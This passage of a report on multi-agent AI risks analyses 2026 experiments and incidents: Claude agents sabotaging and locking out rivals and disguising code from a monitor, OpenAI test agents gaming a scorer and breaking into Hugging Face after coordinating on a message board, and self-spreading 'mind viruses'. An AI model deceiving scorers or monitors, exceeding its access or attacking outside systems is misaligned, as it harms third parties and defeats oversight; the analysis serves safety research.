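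Anthropic's examples are too selective to show how large this effect is in practice. The study has no comparison group of people, and the agents all ran on the same model with much the same instructions. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. But agents can also become more alike by copying one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives the example of an OpenAI agent that used exploits other agents had suggested.

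### The flooded queue

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

This resembles the repeated requests that keep many computer systems overloaded after a failure. It probably passes both the isolation test and the replacement test. An agent with the queue to itself would have had no other agents to crowd out, and if any one agent had been removed, the others would still have flooded the system.

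Anthropic does not report how many agents took part, which model they ran or how many jobs the system could have handled. At 30 requests a second, one program would need about 22 hours to send 2.4 million. If the system only had room for 117 jobs, the requests wasted a great deal of effort but did not reduce the number of jobs it handled.

Anthropic treats the flood as a result of sameness. Incentives could produce it just as well, as an experiment with a shared server suggests. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave five agents a server with 20 units of computing power per round. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied metastable failures.) The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server cut everyone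 back:

units received = units requested × (20 ÷ total requested)²

If all five agents request 4 units, each receives 4. If one requests 8 while the others stay at 4, it receives about 5.6 and the others about 2.8. Under this formula, an agent gets the most by requesting 8, whatever the others do. If all five act in their own interest and request 8, each receives 2, half of what each would receive if all requested 4.

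Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, telling the agents to put the quality of their own work first, to put avoiding an overload first, or to pursue both goals without a ranking. The last two reduced the overload, but none of the three eliminated it. Each version ran for only five rounds, so the size of the difference means little. The formula is better evidence than the runs because it shows that a mixed group of agents would have the same incentive as identical ones.

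Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing, but says this would depend on their instructions and their willingness to cooperate. On Huang's server, any agent would gain by breaking such an agreement. A fixed limit of 4 units per agent would be more reliable, but it would waste capacity whenever some agents needed less.

### Facts that nobody pools

A group can also fail when its members share a goal and together hold all the information they need. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer.

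In an invented example, four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Alice, and each knows a different one of the four points in favour of Beth. Each agent therefore sees more points for Alice, although together they have more for Beth. They will choose correctly only if each mentions what it alone knows and takes the others' facts seriously.

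Anthropic ran 400 episodes of such tasks per model. In each episode, four agents discussed two options and then voted. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17 to 36% with the other models. Single agents that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

If four agents voted by coin toss, the right option would get at least three votes 31% of the time (5 cases in 16). The weaker groups therefore did about as well as chance or worse, even though their models could solve the problem alone. They failed because of how they shared and weighed the facts.

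In a separate test, a Claude agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the lies, but nobody had warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Making agents more sceptical of everyone would improve these results but worsen the hidden-profile results.

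#### Authority, majorities and missing questions

How a group is organised can matter as much as the model. Huang and colleagues set up a chain of five agents to choose a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines supported. The third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a worse one. The last two checked the plan and wrote the final decision.

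The chain chose the right treatment in all ten runs. The researchers then told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, but warned them that authorities can be wrong. This time the chain chose the wrong treatment in all ten runs. Only this description had changed, so it almost certainly caused the reversal, although a medical system with different instructions might react less strongly.

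Huang and colleagues' news experiment is less convincing. Seven agents searched popular sources quickly, three checked specialist sources carefully, and another agent gave a verdict on a false story. It accepted the story in six of ten runs, and Huang and colleagues suggest it may have followed the majority. But in four of those six runs, more of the agents' judgments called the story fake than true. The popularity and apparent authority of the sources may have swayed the final agent instead.

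Another experiment by Huang and colleagues comes close to the isolation test. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, asked for clarification when it received an ambiguous request alone, but never did so when it was placed in chains of agents that booked travel or traded shares. One chain picked a Springfield without checking which one the user meant. The experiment was small, with three runs for each of four requests, but the contrast was complete. The agents probably didn't ask because each treated its job as carrying out one step, and none of the steps was to ask the user.

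Having a second agent check the first doesn't help much if both rely on the same assumption. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 that received an email claiming an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly dismissed it as a trick, and one praised the "good redundancy" of their matching conclusions. However, they had confirmed the owner's identity through the same account that the email said was compromised. If the warning had been true, both would have trusted the impostor, and their agreement would have made them more confident.

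### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic modelled its conflicting-orders experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing.

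Episodes ended by force, when one agent shut the others out; in passivity, when all but one gave up; in a truce, when all three agreed to stand down or found another solution; or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the successful episodes, the agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

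The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it describes only how episodes ended. In some episodes, one Mythos 5 agent won by force before the group reached a truce. On a company's live system, customers could have lost service before that truce.

A truce also doesn't mean the agents did what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents dropped their users' orders without asking those users. The agents would have done better to stop at once and ask a human, since only a human could decide which order should stand.

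The conflict passes the isolation test, because one agent working alone would simply have rewritten the program. It also passes the replacement test for the agents, since another copy of the same model would probably have behaved similarly. But the contradictory orders are an identifiable source of the harm. Three managers in a large company could give such orders without knowing about one another, and a simple record of who was changing which program would prevent most of the trouble.

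The agents also behaved worse than the trading firms in the Flash Crash or the relays in the Iberian blackout, which were mostly protecting themselves. Locking a colleague out of a shared machine and hiding it would be misconduct in a human employee. The experiment therefore showed both system-level harm and misbehaviour by individual agents, which better training of each agent could reduce.

### Newer models and more realistic settings

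Newer models did better on much of what Anthropic measured. They caught more lies and got more of their changes into the shared game, and Mythos 5 was by far the best at pooling facts and reaching truces. But Anthropic concludes that good coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent separately. This conclusion seems too pessimistic about pooling facts, where scores rose with the models' general ability. It fits the conflict experiment better, because Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before resolving the dispute, and a more capable agent can use force sooner.

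Huang and colleagues also found a case where a more capable model kept less closely to its role. In a simulated warehouse, an agent assigned to pack goods lost points whenever it had nothing to pack. GPT-4o-mini stayed in its role in all ten runs, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the other agent's work in nine. That may have been a sensible response to the penalty, but it would have surprised anyone who had planned around fixed roles.

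Anthropic does not compare models on sameness or the job queue. Better models might make fewer mistakes without becoming more varied. If 100 identical agents each err 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, they all fail together once in 1,000 occasions instead of once in 100. If the agents were independent, half of them would essentially never fail together, even at the 1% rate.

Most of the groups were copies of a single model. This probably exaggerates the danger of correlated failure, but it may make truces look easier than they are. A Mythos 5 agent that expects its rivals to reason as it does may trust them more readily than it would trust agents from another company. The tasks were also artificial, and the study does not cover models Anthropic has released since August.

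Anthropic was testing its own products and had little commercial reason to invent stories of its models sabotaging one another, so the failures it reported are credible. It is harder to judge whether the examples are typical, because a report is more likely to include a striking run of the job queue than a dull one.

*Agents of Chaos* comes closer to everyday conditions. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat service, and ran them for two weeks. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers gave them ordinary requests and tried to make them fail. The aim was to show that particular failures can happen, so the study gives no failure rates.

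The paper's example of an endless conversation is milder than it first sounds. A person had been prompting the two agents every few messages, but the researchers initially believed the agents were stuck replying to each other, and the owner shut one down in alarm. A researcher was clearly responsible for a later conversation, having told two agents to keep answering each other. They continued for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, some of them on designing rules for working together.

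The agents' influence on one another also had a benefit. A researcher separately asked the two Claude agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When they later discussed this in a shared channel, the agent that had refused warned the other that the request was part of a suspicious pattern. The second agent said it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher and asked their owner for guidance.

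## The OpenAI agents that intruded on Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own task, without internet access.

The two fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

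### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. In each task, an agent must attack a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. Many of the tasks cannot be solved this way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service that the agents shared, and others found it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

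Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. They could have submitted the codes and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the codes were obtained. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check this. The agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had described the aim as stealing the test's solutions.

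On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day other agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. They copied some private data and collected more credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The language model it uses to sort security alerts flagged the break-in. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible.

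Most of the attack had ended before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down but did not establish what it was.

OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, while agents were taking over one of its research clusters. The company began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next. The Decoder noted that at least a week had passed since the first problematic behaviour. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage, and staff rebuilt the service, which erased an earlier message board. The people in charge did not realise what the board had been for.

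### Safeguards that were off

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it used versions that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It ran the tests without the classifiers that stop its public products from doing dangerous security work, and without its monitoring of the models' written reasoning.

These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

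But the missing safeguards don't explain everything. A model that refuses less is more likely to attack a practice program when told to, but that doesn't obviously lead it to attack a company nobody mentioned or take orders from strangers on a message board.

### "Peers doing it"

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

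A few agents refused to take part, and those in the attack sometimes observed limits. One asked the board for consent to email a dataset's owner a polite request for access, sent through an outside service that the agents had broken into. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the email as likely to be unwanted or manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

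*Interactive Alignment (2026)* interprets this as cultural transmission, in which agents pass on beliefs as well as techniques. It gives the example of later agents accepting an earlier agent's mistaken belief about the scorer.

### Spread as in an epidemic

Whether an idea spreads through a group depends on how many others each convert reaches and how likely each of them is to adopt it:

R = contacts × chance of adoption

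The gain of a cascade of ideas, R, is the expected number of agents that each agent converts. If each agent contacts ten others and has a 5% chance of converting each one, R is 0.5, and the idea reaches an average of two agents, including the first, before dying out. If the chance rises to 20%, R is 2, and the tenth round alone would add 1,024 agents in a large enough group.

An idea can die out even if each agent converts more than one other on average. In the second example, the first agent has an 11% chance of converting nobody (0.8¹⁰), and the idea has about a 16% chance of dying out at some point. One trial in which nothing spreads is therefore weak evidence that the idea can't spread.

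A message board can make R high even when few readers act on a post, because a single post can reach every agent. If 1,000 agents read a post and 0.5% act on it, R is 5. But each post gets less attention on a busy board, so the chance of adoption may fall as the number of readers rises.

Three hours after the first message on the OpenAI board, 53 agents had posted. Three hours later, the total was only 76, which does not look like the early growth of a simple epidemic. The stuck agents that were likely to find the board seem to have done so quickly, and many more agents joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

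#### Ideas designed to spread

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues directly measured the spread of "mind viruses", which are ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on. They created these by having a language model rewrite messages repeatedly and keeping the versions that spread best.

In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them tried by direct message to convert the others to an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. An agent counted as converted only if its final notes clearly promoted the idea. AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. Both kinds spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass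 the idea on.

Another experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Each newly converted agent then met others. Here the messages contained specific requests, such as to advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files.

The results depended heavily on where an agent saved the message. Agents converted 55% of the others they met when the message was in a file that loaded automatically as part of their instructions, but 17% when it was in any other file, mostly because they never brought it up. At 55%, two meetings per agent are enough to push R above 1, while at 17% it takes six.

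These rates come from messages refined to spread and tested mainly on two fairly susceptible models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the messages on, but a more capable model is not always safer, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also built an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the same method failed to produce a message that spread. They found several attempts on the real Moltbook, but no sign that any had spread widely.

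The simplest defence, a short paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas, worked best. It stopped almost all transmission, even when the researchers refined new messages against it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the other agent to delete the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

That conclusion may not carry over to the OpenAI agents. In the chain experiment, having a task protected agents because it distracted them from spreading the message. On the OpenAI board, the messages offered help with a task the reader had failed at, so working on the task drew agents to them. The posts also didn't need to include a request to copy them, so a warning about self-spreading ideas might not make an agent suspicious of a useful tip. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that the weak spread in these experiments may partly reflect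 how hard it is to simulate ideas that would arise and spread in real groups.

#### Influence without an argument

A warning is even less likely to help if there is nothing suspicious to read. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal prompting, in which words with no apparent connection to a subject make a model favour it. They exposed one agent in a network of six to such words and tried two ways of connecting the agents. The bias weakened as it spread, but it reached the whole network and did not disappear.

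A bias that weakens as it spreads between agents is less dangerous than an idea that each agent adopts in full. If a bias lost a third of its strength at each step, for example, only 13% would remain after five steps. But in a small, closely connected team, the bias may not need to travel that far. A monitor that checks the agents' messages for harmful content would also find little.

### Did the group make its members worse?

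One interpretation is that ordinary agents joined the attack under the influence of other agents. Among the agents active on the board during the attack, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July. Some agents hurt their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each wanted only a high score for itself.

Research on organised groups makes this reading more plausible. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. Ten were consulting jobs, such as raising a bank's profits, based on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were software projects, one of them a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where cutting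 costs meant missing cases.

The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

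Shen and colleagues trace the gap partly to the division of labour. Agents given a narrow part of the job lost track of the ethical limits on the whole. Agents also stopped emailing colleagues that refused to take part, so the objections never reached the final proposal. Similarly, agents on the OpenAI board that objected to the attack could leave, but the rest carried on without them. However, Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and they do not claim that every model shows the gap.

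The other reading is that the agents were already misbehaving and the group only helped. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% figure comes from an unrepresentative set of agents. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

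OpenAI's training may have encouraged the cheating. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their surroundings they were not supposed to touch, and the training rewarded this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. The same research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the sudden rise began just after one agent had shown that a way into Hugging Face worked. Some of the rise may therefore be a correlated failure, in which near-identical agents responded alike to the same opportunity.

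The agents' stated motives fit this second reading somewhat better. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer, but only 21 as mentioning helping peers or the group. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and an agent can follow other agents without saying so in its reasoning.

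The most likely explanation combines the two. The agents were willing to cheat before they had the board, but the board turned many separate attempts to cheat into an attack on another company. Agents got the means for the attack from it, and the false belief that kept them going after they had the answers also spread there. The break-in probably passes the isolation test, since Wijk and colleagues judged that the group achieved things even a long-running agent could not have achieved alone. It also passes the replacement test for any single agent, but not for the research model or the way OpenAI ran its test, because changing either might well have prevented the attack.

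### What further investigation could settle

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and may have missed others.

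A closer study of the existing transcripts could show what each agent was doing before it found the board. If most were already trying to break into outside systems, the group mainly supplied better tools. If most were trying minor shortcuts and turned to Hugging Face only after reading other agents' messages, the group made their behavior worse.

Training records could show where the agents' habit of cooperating originated. OpenAI believes it came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that training models while a message board was active created a feedback loop of bad behaviour, and warns that outsiders may never learn enough to be sure.

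An experiment would give the clearest answer. OpenAI could run the same model on the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the internet, giving some agents no message board, some a board with harmless posts, and some a board where other agents were already attacking a company. The difference between the last two groups would measure how much the other agents' attacks influenced behavior. Only OpenAI could do this with the original model, which it has deactivated and encrypted.

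## Threat models for many interacting AI agents

The six cases range from a plunge in share prices to a fight between programming assistants, but they have a good deal in common.

| Case | Trigger | Amplifier | Speed | What the agents shared | Who owned the system | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | A fund's large automated sale of futures | Fast traders resold the contracts, and the extra volume probably sped up the fund's program | Minutes | One futures market and similar position limits | An exchange and many trading firms | In futures, a five-second pause, after which buyers returned |
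| Pricing programs | None needed | Programs answer price cuts, so cutting stops paying | Months to years | A local market, perhaps one developer's software | Competing sellers | No recorded end |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Falling renewable output, then a disconnection near Granada | Each plant that disconnected raised the voltage at others | About 90 seconds | One grid with little voltage margin | A grid operator and many plant owners | Collapse of the grid |
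| Amazon outage, 2025 | A blank address for one database | Unfinished work rejoined the queue, and failover removed healthy machines | Hours | One database and one updating program | Amazon | Engineers throttled work and switched off failover |
| Claude experiments, 2026 | A crowded queue, or contradictory orders | Agents copied or retaliated against one another's moves | Up to four hours in the conflict test | One model | Anthropic | A truce, force or the end of the test |
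| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | One agent's request for help | A message board spread methods and beliefs | Days | Mostly one model, and an internal service | OpenAI ran the agents, Hugging Face owned the target | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |

In every case the agents affected one another through something they all used, such as a price, a voltage, a queue or a message board. Anyone who watched a single agent would have missed most of the danger. The agents rarely stopped by themselves, and the main exception is the truces between Claude agents.

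The cases differ most in speed and ownership, which largely determine who can step in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation may run every agent, as Amazon did. Several may share an environment under agreed rules, as on an exchange or a power grid. Or the agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody governs them all and a single organisation can do little. The Hugging Face intrusion does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because OpenAI ran all the agents but they reached a company that had not agreed to any rules for them.

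These cases suggest six threat models, or accounts of how a harm could occur. Evidence from deployed AI agents or laboratory tests supports some of them, but the only support for the others is an analogy with older automation.

### Self-protection that spreads the damage

Many agents have a rule for when to withdraw, which protects their owners. But if an agent was helping to support a shared system, its withdrawal pushes the other agents closer to their own limits. Relays spread the Iberian blackout this way.

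Suppose a wholesaler buys on credit from 40 suppliers. Each supplier has an AI agent that demands payment in advance if the wholesaler looks likely to run short of cash. When one agent demands early payment, the wholesaler has less cash left, which prompts the next agent to do the same. The wholesaler could go bankrupt even though it could have paid everyone on the usual schedule. Its staff and customers would suffer, and the suppliers would lose a buyer.

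A run like this requires agents with similar limits and a wholesaler with little cash in reserve. The most useful early sign is the number of agents close to their limits, which can rise before anything has gone wrong. Nervous human creditors can cause the same kind of run, so AI would mainly make it faster and more uniform. The only evidence for this threat is by analogy.

### Similar agents rushing one resource

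Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choice. This becomes a problem when the choice uses up something scarce. The problem requires a limited supply, agents that react alike to the same signal, and a reaction that strengthens the signal.

Claude agents showed part of this pattern in the laboratory when they flooded a job queue. Anthropic saw something similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents could talk, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

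*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents on the same base model may fail together. It adds that a company can't learn how reliable its whole system is by measuring this tendency, because that depends on how the agents affect one another, as an invented example shows.

#### A false report of a shortage

Three hundred factories each use 10 boxes of valves a day, and valve makers produce exactly the 3,000 boxes the factories need. Each factory has an AI purchasing agent that runs on one of two or three models. One morning a news site wrongly reports a fire at a valve plant. Some agents order a total of 3,000 extra boxes, which adds a day to the makers' delivery time.

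Every agent can see the delivery time. For each day it lengthens, an agent running Model A orders two more days' supply, or 20 boxes. Agents on other models are calmer and order a quarter of a day's supply, or 2.5 boxes. If s is the share of factories using Model A, one day of delay leads to 300 × (20s + 2.5(1 − s)) extra boxes. Dividing by the 3,000 boxes that make up a day's production gives the further delay, in days, that each day of delay causes:

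gain = 0.25 + 1.75s

| Share using Model A | Gain | Added delay after ten rounds | Final added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |
| One third | 0.83 | 5 days | 6 days |
| 40% | 0.95 | 8 days | 20 days |
| 50% | 1.125 | 18 days | No limit |

The gain passes 1 when about 43% of the factories use Model A. The panic dies out if three models divide the market equally, but sustains itself if two do. Only the number of agents using each rule changes between rows of the table.

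Correcting the news story may not help. After the first round, valves really are slow to arrive, so an agent that checks with the makers will find a shortage. If a manager asks why the agent is ordering more, it can truthfully answer that delivery times have grown. A factory that switches to a less reactive agent may run out of valves first, so no factory has much reason to switch.

In practice the factories stop buying when they reach the limits of their budgets or warehouses. By then they have more valves than they need, so the makers go from a boom to a slump. Small factories that could not afford to stockpile are probably hurt most.

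The best early sign that a panic will keep growing is that each round of extra orders is larger than the last. The total is much less informative. After three rounds, the added delay is 2.9 days if 40% of factories use Model A and 3.4 days if 50% do, but only the panic in the 50% case will keep growing.

More models usually help, but two can be worse than one. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of overreacting to a given report as Model A did, independently of the others. If every factory uses the same model, a self-sustaining panic happens 10% of the time. With two equally popular models it happens 19% of the time, because either one has enough factories to sustain the panic alone, though the panic would be slower unless both overreacted. With three equally popular models, at least two must overreact to sustain a panic, and the chance falls to 2.8%.

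Models from different companies may make similar errors because the companies train them on much of the same material. Agents running on the same model, meanwhile, can behave differently if their instructions differ. A model's market share is therefore only a rough guide to how many agents will react alike.

#### Herding in finance

Financial regulators have looked closely at this danger, which they call herding. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same trigger. The Bank had told Parliament in April that its tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could worsen a selloff, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

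Few trading firms seem to have handed important decisions to agents so far. In a Cambridge survey that Seers (2026) cites, 52% of finance firms said they were already using AI agents. But Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April that AI use did not yet pose a systemic risk. It also reports that three cloud providers supply 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure. An outage at one of them could therefore stop many agents at once. The firms' agents would not necessarily make the same trades, because firms can run different models on the same provider's machines.

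The committee returned to the subject in November and examined how agents at different institutions might affect markets by responding to similar information, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and how they interact. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began consulting in June on sound practices for adopting AI.

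The experimental evidence is more mixed than these warnings. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes simulated markets in which language models traded an asset whose true value the researchers controlled. Only the agents' orders set the price. Some markets contained copies of a single model, and others contained a mix of different models.

The agents' strategies varied less than people's do, as the herding theory predicts, but the agents mostly kept the price near the asset's true value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. Similar agents can evidently steady a market when they share a correct belief. A market with a known true value is a poor test of the harder case, where agents share a false belief that their own trades seem to confirm, as in the valve example.

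The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is running a more direct test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. BIS plans to compare them with rule-based agents, look for what makes them act alike, and study whether they amplify stress. It listed the project as ongoing in June.

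For now, there is laboratory evidence that similar agents can crowd a shared resource, but no documented case of language-model agents causing a market crash.

### Retries and repairs that sustain an overload

This threat requires a service close to its capacity and agents that keep trying when a task fails. A simple program usually repeats the same request, but a language-model agent may also try another tool, open a support ticket or start a helper agent. Owners often value this persistence, but it can multiply the load on the service.

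If a fraction f of attempts fail and each failure leads to r new attempts, then

gain = f × r

A program that makes one new attempt per failure has a gain of 1 only if every attempt fails. An agent that tries three other routes after each failure reaches a gain of 1 when a third of attempts fail. The extra load then makes more attempts fail, so the gain keeps rising. Everyone who needs the service suffers, including people whose own agents make few requests.

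Operators can watch for a rise in attempts per completed job, which may show up while the service still seems to work. They should also check whether repairs are competing with ordinary work for scarce resources, as they did during the Amazon outage.

So far, the claim that a retry loop among AI agents would outlast its trigger is supported only by analogy. The Claude job queue shows that agents can flood a service in the laboratory, and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents caused an outage in July 2026. Neither case shows that the overload would have continued once its original cause was gone.

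### A stable harmful outcome that raises no alarm

Sellers' pricing programs can keep prices too high for years without anything crashing or anyone complaining. This requires that the agents interact repeatedly, that they see one another's actions, and that the harm falls on someone else.

Agents that expect retaliation gradually stop undercutting one another. Eventually prices stop moving much, which can look like a healthy, calm market.

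Products other than petrol are also at risk. One of Darius and colleagues' scenarios is tacit collusion between agents that trade electricity. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could collude.

One useful early sign is that margins rise only after the last local competitor adopts the software. Another is that costs fall but customers' prices do not. The German petrol stations provide strong evidence from deployed pricing programs. The evidence for language-model agents comes from laboratory experiments, and the results vary with the model and its instructions.

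### Behaviour copied from agent to agent

A stuck agent has good reason to read what other agents have tried. If they have found a way to cheat, it may copy both the method and their reasons for thinking it acceptable. This can happen only where agents can leave messages, even if nobody intended the place for that, and where agents with the same problem read them. On the OpenAI message board, a tip led to a break-in that harmed a company with no part in the test.

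A second incident suggests that this was not limited to OpenAI's models. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. The copies also used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Agents can also develop the same bad behaviour without copying one another. Thousands of agents may work on one company's code, and a misleading file in it could influence all of them. The foundation therefore recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, ideally from another family, which is less likely to be misled by the same file.

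It also argues that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals, because an agent with a modest goal rarely needs help. This seems plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The OpenAI agents looked for help when they were stuck, but the group never tried to do more than pass its test.

Early signs include agents leaving messages in places meant for something else, such as file names, and a sudden rise in the number of agents using the same unusual method. The evidence is partway between a laboratory result and a deployment incident, because the agents broke into a real company's systems during an OpenAI test with several safeguards turned off.

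### Conflict between incompatible instructions

Two agents can each follow their orders and still prevent each other from finishing. This can happen whenever they have access to the same program, file or budget and their orders are incompatible. The danger grows if neither knows about the other's orders.

Each agent may then interpret the other's changes as obstruction and retaliate, as happened in Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. The sabotage eventually included code that copied itself. On a live system, this would first harm customers who lost service, then the user whose instructions were overridden.

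Agents repeatedly undoing changes is an early warning sign, and agents removing one another's access is a later, more serious one. The detailed evidence comes from the laboratory, because Anthropic did not say how often the deployed agents that inspired its experiment behaved this way or whether they did any damage.

### Where the analogy with older automation fails

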